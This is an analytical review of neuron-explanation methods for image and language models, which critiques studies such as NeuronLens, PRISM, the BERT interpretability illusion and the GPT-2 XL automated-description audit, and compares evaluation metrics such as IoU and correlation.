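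An earlier version of the 2026 study also ran formulae through the simulation test. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, report these correlations:

| Explanation | Attributes per neuron | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for the top 0.5%, Broden labels | 3 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Five ranges, Broden labels | 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
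| Five ranges, Broden labels | 15 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| INVERT formula, ImageNet labels | 3 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Sum, ImageNet labels | 4.4 (ViT: 2.0) | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Sum, SigLIP | 4.7 (ViT: 1.8) | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The five-range explanations do badly here, although they cover all the non-zero activations. The list of attributes is probably a major cause. Broden has few names for animal species, which are important in ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues expect Broden to better suit networks trained on scenes. INVERT, which builds formulae from ImageNet labels, comes much closer to the sums on ResNet-50 and uses fewer attributes.

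On the vision transformer, the sums have a much larger lead over INVERT. But they also score 0.27 to INVERT's 0.13 when both methods may use only one attribute, so much of the difference must come from how the methods choose attributes. INVERT looks for attributes that separate high activations from low ones, while the sums are fitted to minimise the error of the predicted activation, which is closer to what the test measures. The table is good evidence for fitting explanations to the whole range of activations, but little evidence on whether adding attributes is better than combining them with AND, OR and NOT.

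### Human raters and newer methods

A simulator can make mistakes that people would not, so *Beyond Top Activations* repeated the comparison with human raters. The study compared five methods, each limited to one attribute per neuron, on 100 neurons from each of two networks. For each explanation, three people checked each of 180 images for the attribute. Because most attributes are rare, the researchers chose more of the images likely to affect the correlation and corrected for this when calculating the correlation.

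The one-attribute version of the linear explanations scored highest, but its correlation was only about 0.2. Two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think the language-model methods describe the highest activations too specifically and vary more in quality between neurons.

The main scores from this study, however, combine the human ratings with SigLIP's estimate of whether the attribute is present, which may favour explanations generated partly with SigLIP. With a neutral starting estimate instead, the linear explanations still scored highest, but their lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant.

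A method from 2026 gives further evidence that high activations are a poor guide to the rest. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, have a language model propose labels and an image generator draw pictures of them. They keep the label whose pictures give the highest average activation. Compared with simply taking the best label from the starting list, this search raised the chance that a picture of the label activates the neuron more than a random photograph does, from 0.90 to 0.95. The correlation over all images barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.047. (These correlations are much lower than the earlier ones even for the same methods, so one should compare them only with each other.)

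Joining a neuron's three best labels with "AND" raised the average correlation to 0.072. The joined phrase works more like a sum than a logical AND, because the simulator compares each image with the whole phrase, and an image that shows only one of the three things can still match it fairly well.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron into subunits instead of changing the explanation. The method groups the neuron's highest activations by which neurons in the previous layer contributed most. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits, one for each group, so that the subunits always add up exactly to the original neuron. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the one-attribute simulation score rose from 0.105 for the original neurons to 0.341 for the subunits. This supports the view that many neurons score poorly because they mix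 several responses. However, splitting neurons produces up to eight times as many explanations to read, and a correlation of 0.341 still leaves almost nine tenths of the variation in a subunit's activation unexplained.

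## Activation ranges in language models

The studies of image classifiers start from a range of activations and look for attributes that fit it. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) do the reverse for language models in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. Their method, NeuronLens, starts from an attribute, such as "sports news", and finds the range in which a neuron's activations on such texts fall.

### One range per class

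A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates the list. Haider and colleagues treat each number in the list as a neuron. Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about three billion weights, has 3,072 of these neurons per layer, and GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has 768. Haider and colleagues record activations near the end of the network and at only one token per text, just before the model outputs the text's class.

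The attributes are the class labels of existing datasets. AG-News sorts news stories into world, sports, business, and science and technology. DBPedia-14 sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 kinds, such as companies, and Emotions sorts short messages into six feelings. Each text has exactly one label, so there are no labels to combine with AND, OR or NOT.

For each neuron and class, Haider and colleagues compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the neuron's activations on the class's texts. The range for the class is

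[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

If the activations follow a normal distribution, this range contains 98.8% of them. Detection accuracy is therefore close to 1 by construction, but activation coverage may be much lower. If four equally common classes had identical activations, only a quarter of the texts in each class's range would belong to that class, and the IoU would also be about 0.25.

### Are the activations bell-shaped?

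Haider and colleagues tested the bell shape in several ways. For Llama, the average skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) is almost exactly 0, and the average kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) is between 3.2 and 4.0. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The average skewness is weak evidence, because positive and negative skews cancel out across neurons.

They also measured the largest gap between each neuron's cumulative distribution and that of a normal curve. In every dataset, at least 91% of neurons stayed within the study's limit of 0.1. This limit is generous, since a completely flat distribution would pass with a gap of about 0.06, although its kurtosis of 1.8 would show that it isn't normal. Together, the figures make a rough bell shape plausible for most neurons.

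But a bell shape does not show that a neuron represents the class, because many small, unrelated influences also produce a bell curve when they add up. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared copies of GPT-2 trained from five different random starting points. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other copies, and these neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Their weighted sums were highly skewed, mostly negative with occasional high values. The remaining neurons had a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a bell curve. The comparison is loose because the paper studied a different kind of unit and pooled all tokens of general text, but it gives no reason to expect bell-shaped neurons to be the interpretable ones.

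### Neuron 1525

The main example is neuron 1525 of Llama, which Haider and colleagues associate with science and technology news. They collected ten stories at the lower end of its range, ten near the mean and ten at the upper end, and print three of each:

| Activation | Stories | Assigned theme |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | a gene that turns mice into "marathon racers"; soldiers voting by e-mail; a record-breaking IBM supercomputer | world / sports |
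| Mean | a chip from Sony, IBM and Toshiba; a dual-core chip from AMD; multimedia technology from the chip designer Arm | science and technology |
| Upper end | Wi-Fi subscription prices; a phone company's shares rising on a reported deal with Motorola; new features for a messaging service | business |

They conclude that the meaning changes with the activation, from world news and sport through technology to business.

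Another language model, Gemini Pro, produced the themes. Haider and colleagues gave it the possible class labels and told it which part of the range the stories came from, which could easily influence its answer. None of the three stories at the lower end is about sport. The sports theme seems to come from the word "marathon" in a report about mouse genetics. Similarly, one "world / sports" story for neuron 2587 has the headline "Put Me in, Coach!" but is about the company Coach joining a stock index. Gemini Pro isn't needed to judge the themes, because every story in AG-News already has a class label. Counting the sports stories at each activation would show whether their share rises towards the lower end.

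The stories may follow a different pattern. All three at the mean are about computer chips, and all three at the upper end are about communication services (Wi-Fi, mobile phones and messaging). Six stories are too few to establish this, but if the pattern is real, the label "business" doesn't capture it.

### How much the ranges overlap

Haider and colleagues write that the activations of different classes overlap little. But ranges this wide overlap unless the class means are at least five standard deviations apart. The table shows the results for smaller distances, assuming that both classes have bell curves of the same width. The last column assumes four equally common classes, three of which have the same mean.

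| Distance between means | Area shared by the two curves | Other class's activations inside the range | Texts in the range that belong to the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0σ | 100% | 99% | 25% |
| 1σ | 62% | 93% | 26% |
| 2σ | 32% | 69% | 32% |
| 3σ | 13% | 31% | 52% |
| 4σ | 5% | 7% | 83% |
| 5σ | 1% | 1% | 98% |

At a distance of 2σ, more than two thirds of the other class's activations are inside the range, even though the two curves look clearly different on a plot. A text in the range is only slightly more likely than average to belong to the class.

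The paper's appendix reports how much pairs of classes overlap. For Llama on AG-News, only 18% of pairs overlap by less than a quarter, and 56% overlap by more than half. On Emotions, the figures are 4% and 76%. The classes are much better separated in GPT-2 on DBPedia, where 67% of pairs overlap by less than a quarter, and in BERT, an older model that reads the whole text at once, where 52% to 86% do, depending on the dataset.

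The classes can be poorly separated even when the overlap is below a quarter. If overlap means the area shared by two equal bell curves, an overlap of exactly a quarter puts their means 2.3σ apart, and 58% of the other class's activations are still in the range. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions partly overlap and that their method can't fully separate the classes. "Limited overlap" fairly describes some of their models and datasets, but not Llama.

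### Erasing a class

The most important test is whether the ranges allow researchers to make a model fail on one class while staying accurate on the others. For each class, Haider and colleagues select the neurons with the largest average absolute activation on its texts. They take half of the layer in GPT-2 (384 neurons) and 30% in Llama (about 920). They then compare setting these neurons to zero for every text with setting each one to zero only when its activation lies in the class's range.

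Both interventions remove most of the accuracy on the target class. In GPT-2 on DBPedia, it falls by 0.810 with whole neurons and by 0.782 with ranges. The main difference is in the damage to other classes:

| Model and dataset | Pairs overlapping by less than a quarter | Accuracy lost on other classes, whole neurons | Accuracy lost on other classes, ranges | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 67% | 0.154 | 0.015 | 90% |
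| GPT-2, AG-News | 23% | 0.155 | 0.063 | 59% |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 22% | 0.103 | 0.044 | 57% |
| Llama, DBPedia | 27% | 0.912 | 0.663 | 27% |
| Llama, AG-News | 18% | 0.660 | 0.484 | 27% |
| Llama, Emotions | 4% | 0.696 | 0.594 | 15% |

Ranges reduce the damage in every row, and within each model they help most on the dataset whose classes overlap least. This supports the idea behind the method. But even with ranges, Llama loses about half or more of its accuracy on the classes that were supposed to be preserved.

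The results are better for some narrower attributes. Haider and colleagues also tested Llama on choosing the next word, such as the right pronoun. Erasing "they" by whole neurons lowered accuracy by 0.50 on "they" and by 0.40 on other pronouns. Erasing it by activation ranges lowered accuracy by 0.61 on "they" and by only 0.09 on other pronouns.

Intervening on ranges also does less harm to the model's general ability to predict text than intervening on whole neurons. This ability is usually measured by *perplexity*, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text is normally 7.0. After the AG-News interventions, it was 12.8 with whole neurons and 8.0 with ranges. One possible reason is that the ranges are based on activations just before the model names a class. Activations on ordinary text may often fall outside these ranges,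 so the intervention would have little effect on them.

### What the erasure test can show

The comparison favours ranges from the start. On texts of the target class, the two interventions are almost the same, because nearly all activations are in the range. On other texts, the range version zeroes only some of the activations that the whole-neuron version zeroes, so one would expect it to do less damage.

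Less zeroing does not always mean less damage, though. In GPT-2 on AG-News, the average confidence on other classes (the probability the model gives to the correct answer) fell by 0.163 with whole neurons and by 0.223 with ranges. The results by class explain why:

| Erased class | Confidence lost on other classes, whole neurons | Confidence lost on other classes, ranges |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.224 | 0.008 |
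| Sports | 0.257 | 0.069 |
| Business | 0.132 | 0.306 |
| Science and technology | 0.037 | 0.510 |

Ranges work very well for world news but badly for science and technology, perhaps because zeroing some neurons but not others creates combinations of activations that never occurred in training. Haider and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried other layers of GPT-2 on Emotions. In layer 10, ranges lowered accuracy on the other emotions by an average of 0.23, compared with 0.14 for whole neurons.

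As in Oikarinen and Weng's tests on images, setting activations to zero may exaggerate the effect, because it also removes any constant part. Haider and colleagues' method of selecting neurons makes this worse, since a neuron with the same high activation on every text would be selected for every class. They would call it polysemantic, as they do any neuron selected for more than one class. When they replaced activations with the neuron's average on Wikipedia text instead of zero, Llama's accuracy on other AG-News classes fell by 0.38 with whole neurons and 0.33 with ranges. The difference was much smaller than with zeros, though ranges still had a large advantage in perplexity.

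The test also can't confirm the range of any single neuron, because it changes hundreds of neurons at once. Testing neuron 1525 would require changing only that neuron, within its range, and checking whether the model's answers on technology stories get worse.

### A retest with other models

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) repeated the erasure test on two other language models. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, intervening on ranges lowered accuracy on AG-News by 0.276 for the target class and 0.194 for the others. Intervening on whole neurons lowered it by 0.284 and 0.187, so using ranges made the erasure no more selective. The two interventions were also practically tied on three of the other four datasets. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion weights, ranges did slightly better on all five datasets.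 Ranges had a much clearer advantage in perplexity, which on Gemma rose by 1.0 with ranges and by 16.9 with whole neurons.

Fereidouni and colleagues also measured how well each neuron separates the classes, using a score from 0 (identical activations for all classes) to 1 (no overlap). Gemma's neurons average 0.366 on AG-News. A neuron's activation provides a share of the information needed to identify the class, and that share equals the square of the score. For a neuron with the average score, this is 13%, or 0.27 of the 2 bits needed to tell four classes apart.

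They then replaced the fixed range with a probability. If f(x | c) is the density of activation x among texts of class c, and all classes are equally common, the probability that a text with this activation belongs to the target class t is

π(x) = f(x | t) / Σ f(x | c)

where the sum covers all classes. Within the range, the new method multiplies the activation by 1 − π(x). An activation that is equally typical of four classes keeps three quarters of its value, while one that occurs almost only in the target class drops to nearly zero. On Gemma and AG-News, this lowered accuracy by 0.356 for the target class and by only 0.008 for the others, and perplexity rose by 0.4.

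This result suggests that whether an activation falls in a class's range matters less than how rarely other classes produce the same activation. The comparison is imperfect because the new method changes every neuron in the layer, not only the top 30%. It was also not better on every dataset. On DBPedia, it did little damage to the other classes but lowered accuracy on the target class by only 0.126, compared with 0.357 for ranges.

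### Several descriptions for the highest activations

PRISM, a method by Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, also gives each neuron more than one explanation, but it divides the texts by meaning and not by activation. It has three steps:

1. Average the neuron's activation over each text excerpt of 512 tokens, and sample 1,000 excerpts from the top 1%.
2. Turn each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use K-means to sort the excerpts into five groups.
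3. Show a language model the 20 excerpts with the highest activations in each group, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.

PRISM gives several descriptions of one neuron in GPT-2 XL that an earlier OpenAI project had listed as possibly having a single meaning. The descriptions include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

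The method always produces five groups, even for a neuron that responds to only one thing, so Kopf and colleagues also measure how similar the five descriptions are. Similar descriptions suggest that the neuron has one meaning. Different descriptions are weaker evidence of several meanings, because the groups reflect the topics of whole excerpts. A neuron that responds to numbers could be active in recipes, football reports and price lists, and its descriptions might differ only because they mention these settings. When a co-author labelled some of the groups by hand, the language model's descriptions tended to include more context than the hand-written labels.

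To test a description, Kopf and colleagues have a language model write ten texts that fit it. The score, AUC, is the chance that one of these texts has a higher average activation than a random text. A useless description should score about 0.5.

| Descriptions | Average of the five, GPT-2 XL | Best of the five, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Descriptions taken from other neurons | 0.52 | 0.65 |

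PRISM's descriptions clearly contain information about the neuron, since they score much higher than descriptions of other neurons. The evidence that they are more accurate than a single description is weaker. Kopf and colleagues compare PRISM's best score of 0.85 with 0.64 for an earlier method that writes one description per neuron, but the best of five descriptions from the wrong neurons reaches 0.65. On average, PRISM's descriptions score about the same as single descriptions. On Llama 3.1 8B, they average 0.52, compared with 0.55 for a different single-description method.

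Kopf and colleagues also applied the method to lower activations in GPT-2 XL. The best description scored 0.85 for excerpts from the top quarter and 0.69 for those from the bottom quarter. They conclude that descriptions are better for high activations. However, the score, AUC, is high only when a description's texts produce high activations. A perfect description of the texts with the lowest activations would score below 0.5, so AUC doesn't measure whether descriptions of lower ranges are correct. Measuring that would require checking whether the new texts produce activations in the described range.

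*NeuronScope* (2026) takes the opposite order. One language model describes what activates the neuron, and another splits the description into separate conditions.

### What formulae over text attributes would add

PRISM's five descriptions, joined by OR, amount to a formula for one range, the top 1%. NeuronLens covers nearly all of a neuron's activations on a class but has only one label for each range. Applying a method like the one La Rosa and colleagues used for scenes to a language model would combine the two by giving each of a neuron's ranges its own formula.

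The attributes could include single words, as in Mu and Andreas's formulae for sentence pairs, as well as topics, event types and word positions. Geng and colleagues already use positions in their rules for tweets, with attributes such as "the word 'terrorism' after the subject".

For neuron 1525, such attributes could separate explanations that the class labels mix up. The formula for the upper end of its range might be "communications", "company AND price" or "technology AND NOT chip". All three fit the story about Wi-Fi subscriptions, but they differ on new texts. A story about a free messaging service run by volunteers fits the first and third but not the second. A story about the price of a new chip from AMD fits only the second. Running a few dozen stories of each kind through the model would show which formula best predicts the activation. The label "business" gives no clear prediction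 for either kind.

Formulae would also make overlapping ranges less of a problem. The ranges for two classes may overlap because their texts have something in common, such as company names in both business and technology news. With class labels alone, the neuron seems to separate the texts poorly. A search that included the attribute "names a company" could find that the neuron is very good at separating texts that name companies from texts that don't. If no formula did better than chance, even with a long list of attributes, that would suggest that the information is spread over many neurons.

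## Explanations that score well and fail further tests

The stories behind neuron 1525's themes all came from one collection of news articles, and another collection might have suggested different themes. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily this happens in the language model BERT.

### One neuron, three meanings

Researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the last layer's 768 activations for a marker at the start of the text. Many programs use these activations as a summary of the whole sentence. For a given neuron, the researchers then read the ten sentences in each collection with the highest activations.

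In any single collection, neuron 221 looks easy to interpret:

| Collection | Sentences with the highest activations |
|---|---|
| Quora | questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia | events introduced by a full date, such as an air battle in 1940 |
| Novels | a character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people read each of 87 sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron. Others held the sentences with the highest values for a *random direction*, a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons' activations. The rest held random sentences. The readers knew which collection a set came from, but not which of the three kinds it was.

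| Ten sentences | Sets | Both readers saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The ten sentences that activated a neuron most usually showed a clear pattern, which typically fitted about seven of them. But a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections of sentences.

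Random directions in BERT produced patterns as often as neurons did, whereas in AlexNet random mixtures of neurons matched far fewer labels than the neurons themselves. The two experiments used different standards, since almost any shared property counted as a pattern in BERT. Still, a common theme among the sentences that activate a BERT neuron most strongly is no evidence that the neuron represents anything in particular.

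Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow part of English. A simple classifier could identify most sentences' collection from their activations, so the sentences that activate a neuron most are likely to be very different in two collections. Across all neurons and pairs of collections, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, the ten highest activations in one collection were all lower than those in the other, and a neuron may well need a different explanation for each range.

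The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. If one question about song lyrics has an extreme value for some neuron, other questions about lyrics will probably have high values too. A test of this compared each top sentence's distances to the other top sentences with its distances to its nearest neighbours. The IoU of the two distributions averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are so low that clusters of similar sentences may explain only some of the patterns.

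The third is that people see patterns that aren't there. One reader found 56 patterns per 100 sets and another found 160.

Some meanings hold across collections, but the ten sentences that activate a neuron most are a poor way to find them. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five equal groups by activation and counted 915 common words in each group. In a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily through all five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.6% of pairs had a steady trend in the same direction in all four collections, which is still far more than the 0.06% expected if the collections' trends were unrelated. The words with the most consistent trends were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", which the top sentences would not have suggested.

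### The audit of GPT-2 XL

Reading sentences by hand is slow, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They published descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. They scored each description by simulation, as Oikarinen and Weng later did for images, but they used GPT-4 to make the predictions and tested each description on only ten text excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random.

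Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested a random 300 of them.

In their first test, Huang and colleagues took a description to mean that the neuron's activation is above zero for exactly the words described. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description.

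The neuron activated on 64% of the words that fit its description (detection accuracy), and 50% of the words that activated it fit the description (activation coverage). These figures correspond to an IoU of about 0.39. A neuron described as responding to four-digit years was active on "1959" but not on "2003", and one described as responding to colour words was inactive on "magenta". The descriptions were still far better than ones taken from random neurons, which had almost no correct matches.

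The low activation coverage may be partly due to the choice of range. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from the highest activations, but the test counts every activation above zero, including weak ones that the descriptions were never meant to cover. The choice of range cannot explain the low detection accuracy, because any activation above zero counted and more than a third of the words that fit a description still did not produce one.

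How can a description with such errors score 0.8? Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong for half of the words it names. But the score can reveal this only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

so the description will seem perfect 99.5% of the time.

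The second test was the swap described in the earlier example about years, in which a neuron gets the activation it had on a different input. Huang and colleagues used tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. They swapped a share of the neurons in one or more layers at a time. They chose these neurons by GPT-4's descriptions and scores, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words.

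Neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions changed the answers about as often as random ones, except on tasks with numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their activations did much better than both. In the first layer, the top 20% of these produced 80% of the effect of swapping every neuron. So the model does use these attributes, but GPT-4's descriptions mostly miss the neurons involved, many of which can be found by counting activations.

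Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. A neuron may still have a role if others duplicate it, as with the nitro-group neurons in the molecule network.

### Later tests of descriptions

Later work confirms that a description of what activates a neuron is a poor guide to what the neuron does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found that descriptions based on activating texts miss the effect on the model's output, which descriptions based on the output capture better. Combining both kinds worked best overall. In *ADAG* (2026), a language model writes one description of the texts that activate a neuron and another of the next words that the neuron makes more or less likely.

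*FADE* (2025) replaces the single score with four, and concludes that relying on only one often gives a misleading picture. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses the same four tests:

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Clarity | whether texts written from the description cause activations |
| Responsiveness | whether texts that fit the description better have higher activations |
| Purity | whether the description separates activating texts from others |
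| Faithfulness | whether the model's output fits the description more or less when researchers strengthen or remove the activation |

Even a high average score may be weak evidence of what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored descriptions of patterns across many neurons. In many settings, the scores were about as high for models with random weights as for trained ones. La Rosa and colleagues had used untrained scene networks in a similar way to recognise default formulae.

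Huang and colleagues also object that ordinary language is vague. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. They suggest using a formal language instead. With a logical formula, anyone who has the same labels can work out exactly which inputs it covers. *Semantic Regexes* likewise describes the parts of language models in a structured language.

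### Which scores notice a wrong explanation

A score is useful only if it is lower for a wrong explanation than for the right one. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by damaging good explanations. In the *missing labels test*, they randomly removed half of an explanation's positive labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the *extra labels test*, they randomly added wrong positive labels until the number of positive labels doubled, to imitate a description that is too broad. A measure passes if its score drops noticeably in both tests for more than 90% of neurons.

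A made-up neuron shows how a measure can reward the wrong explanation. Suppose a probing dataset has 10,000 photographs, 400 of which show pets. Of these, 100 show cats, and 20 of the cats are black. The neuron is active on 100 photographs: 80 cats, including all the black ones, and 20 other pets. "Cat" is the most accurate of the three labels below, but several measures prefer another one:

| Measure | Black cat | Cat | Pet |
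|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 0.20 | 0.80 | **1.00** |
| Detection accuracy | **1.00** | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| AUC, as used for PRISM | **0.996** | 0.899 | 0.625 |
| Correlation, 25 active and 25 random photographs | 0.33 | 0.82 | **0.96** |
| Correlation, all photographs | 0.45 | **0.80** | 0.49 |
| IoU | 0.20 | **0.67** | 0.25 |

The fourth row gives the result for a typical sample, drawn to imitate the sampling that Bills and colleagues used. "Pet" is wrong for 300 photographs, but these are only 3% of the dataset, so 25 random photographs usually include at most one of them. With all 10,000 photographs, the correlation for "pet" falls from 0.96 to 0.49.

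AUC has the opposite problem. It measures how often photographs with the label have higher activations than those without it. "Black cat" misses 80 active photographs, but these are less than 1% of the photographs without the label, so they hardly affect the AUC.

The tests on real neurons gave similar results. The figures are averages over vision and language models and show how often the score fell:

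| Measure | After removing labels | After adding labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Detection accuracy | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC, as used for PRISM | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| Correlation, highest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

The other measures that pass are the F1 score, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which averages precision over many cut-offs. F1 always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. Replacing the random labels, an artificial kind of mistake, with real categories such as a broader class of animal gave almost the same results.

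Most failures occur when the neuron is rarely active. If a neuron matches its label exactly and is active on a share γ of the inputs, doubling the number of positive labels lowers accuracy by γ and IoU by 0.5. When γ is one in ten thousand, accuracy falls by only 0.0001, but IoU still falls by 0.5.

These results help explain the two older studies. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the sentences with the highest activations, which measures activation coverage alone. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this another reason for the illusion in BERT. They also attribute the audit's results to the way Bills and colleagues sampled the excerpts, which fails to penalise descriptions that are too broad.

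IoU passes both tests but can still be unreliable for some activation ranges. According to the appendix by Oikarinen and colleagues, random extra labels raise the IoU if, among inputs where the explanation is false, the ratio of active to inactive ones is greater than the current IoU. This condition is unlikely to hold for a narrow range but easy to meet for a wide one.

When a range is wide, making a formula true of more inputs at random can raise its IoU. Suppose the range contains half of all inputs, and a formula is true of a tenth of all inputs, all of them in the range. Its IoU is 0.20. Making the formula true of another tenth of all inputs, chosen at random from the rest, raises the IoU to 0.26 but lowers the correlation between the formula's mask and the range's from 0.33 to 0.22. For wide ranges, such as the sentence neurons' activations above zero, it would be sensible to report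 the correlation as well.

Correlation also did better on neurons whose function is known, mostly final-layer neurons that represent a class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with an explanation and measured how well each score ranked the correct pairings first. On a scale from 0 to 1, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, IoU 0.81 and activation coverage 0.67. But in one network, cosine similarity's performance collapsed when they added 1 to every activation, a change that the next layer could easily cancel.

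Recent studies still use measures of the kind that failed. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of its neurons, then used each description to sort 20 new examples into ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't. It sorted 86.6% of the examples correctly, compared with 66.7% for neurons from an ordinary model of the same width and 50% for guessing.

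This is good evidence that the sparse model's neurons are easier to describe. But because half the examples are active, the result is close to *balanced accuracy*. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of neurons when labels were added. If the sparse neurons are active less often, the test is also less likely to catch descriptions that are too broad, which could account for part of the difference.

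### Testing a label on generated pictures

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, build a test on new inputs into the search for an explanation of image neurons. Their method has three stages:

1. **Select.** Keep neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median activation, and take the 20 photographs with the highest activations for each.
2. **Hypothesise.** Crop these photographs to the active region and group similar crops. The image-text model CLIP picks two labels for each group.
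3. **Verify.** Have an image generator draw pictures of each label, and measure the *activation rate*, the share of pictures that put the activation in the neuron's top 1% for real photographs.

Neuron 162 of a ResNet-18 shows why the third stage is useful. The same high-activation photographs suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", but the activation rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat.

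For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, labels from six earlier methods had average activation rates of 45% to 58%, so around half of the pictures generated from them did not strongly activate the neuron. Many of these labels do contain information, because only 1% of the original photographs reach the threshold for strong activation, by definition. Pictures generated from other neurons' labels would be a better baseline than the photographs, because generated pictures may differ from photographs in ways that affect the activation.

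The new method reached 86%, but only after discarding every label whose activation rate was below the initial average. Without this step it reached 73%, which is a fairer comparison with the earlier methods, since discarding their worst labels would raise their averages too.

Ji and colleagues do not report how many labels failed, but one can estimate a minimum. If 73% was the average before discarding, at least 16% of the labels must have been removed to raise it to 86%. That minimum assumes that none of the removed labels' pictures activated the neuron. If the removed labels averaged 50%, the share would be 37%. Some of these labels may have been right, because a below-average label can still be good. A fixed limit, like the 80% Dalal and colleagues used, would make the number of failures easier to interpret.

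The verification stage measures detection accuracy, so it cannot reject a label that is too narrow. In the example above, "black cat" would have a perfect activation rate. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining generated inputs with a check on existing data, as Huang and colleagues did. The method also needs a generator that can produce the right kind of image. The activation rate was 75% on a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84% on one trained on ordinary scenes.

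Ji and colleagues call this stage an intervention, but it changes only the input, so it does not test whether the neuron affects the output. In a separate test, they ablated a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to cats' eyes, and the network's accuracy fell mainly on cats and their relatives.

### Testing a formula for one range

A formula should keep its score on inputs that the search did not use. Yan and colleagues partly test this by resampling the probing dataset 100 times and repeating the search each time. They report the most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the 100 results. For ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's.

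Resampling can show that a label scored highest by chance, but it would not have exposed the problem with neuron 221, because every resample of the Quora questions still contains only Quora questions. Exposing that problem requires a second dataset from a different source, with the boundaries of the range kept at the same activation values. The second dataset should also resemble what the network normally processes. Otherwise, the result may be a label like "pool table" for a neuron in a bird classifier.

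**Inputs outside the range.** The toy neuron in the first section had the formula "grass AND NOT animal" for activations between 1.0 and 2.0. To test it, one would collect new photographs of grass without animals and count how many activations fall below, inside and above the range. The activation rate of Ji and colleagues would not work here because it counts any activation above a threshold, so it would also count photographs of animals on grass, whose activations are mostly above 3.0.

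One would also need photographs for which the formula is false, in their natural proportions, to see how many have activations in the range anyway. Near misses, such as the same meadow with and without a cow, are especially informative. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* suggests a similar check for part of a formula, which involves collecting the inputs with activations in the range for which that part is false and looking at what they show. For "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", these could be the active pixels that are neither water nor river.

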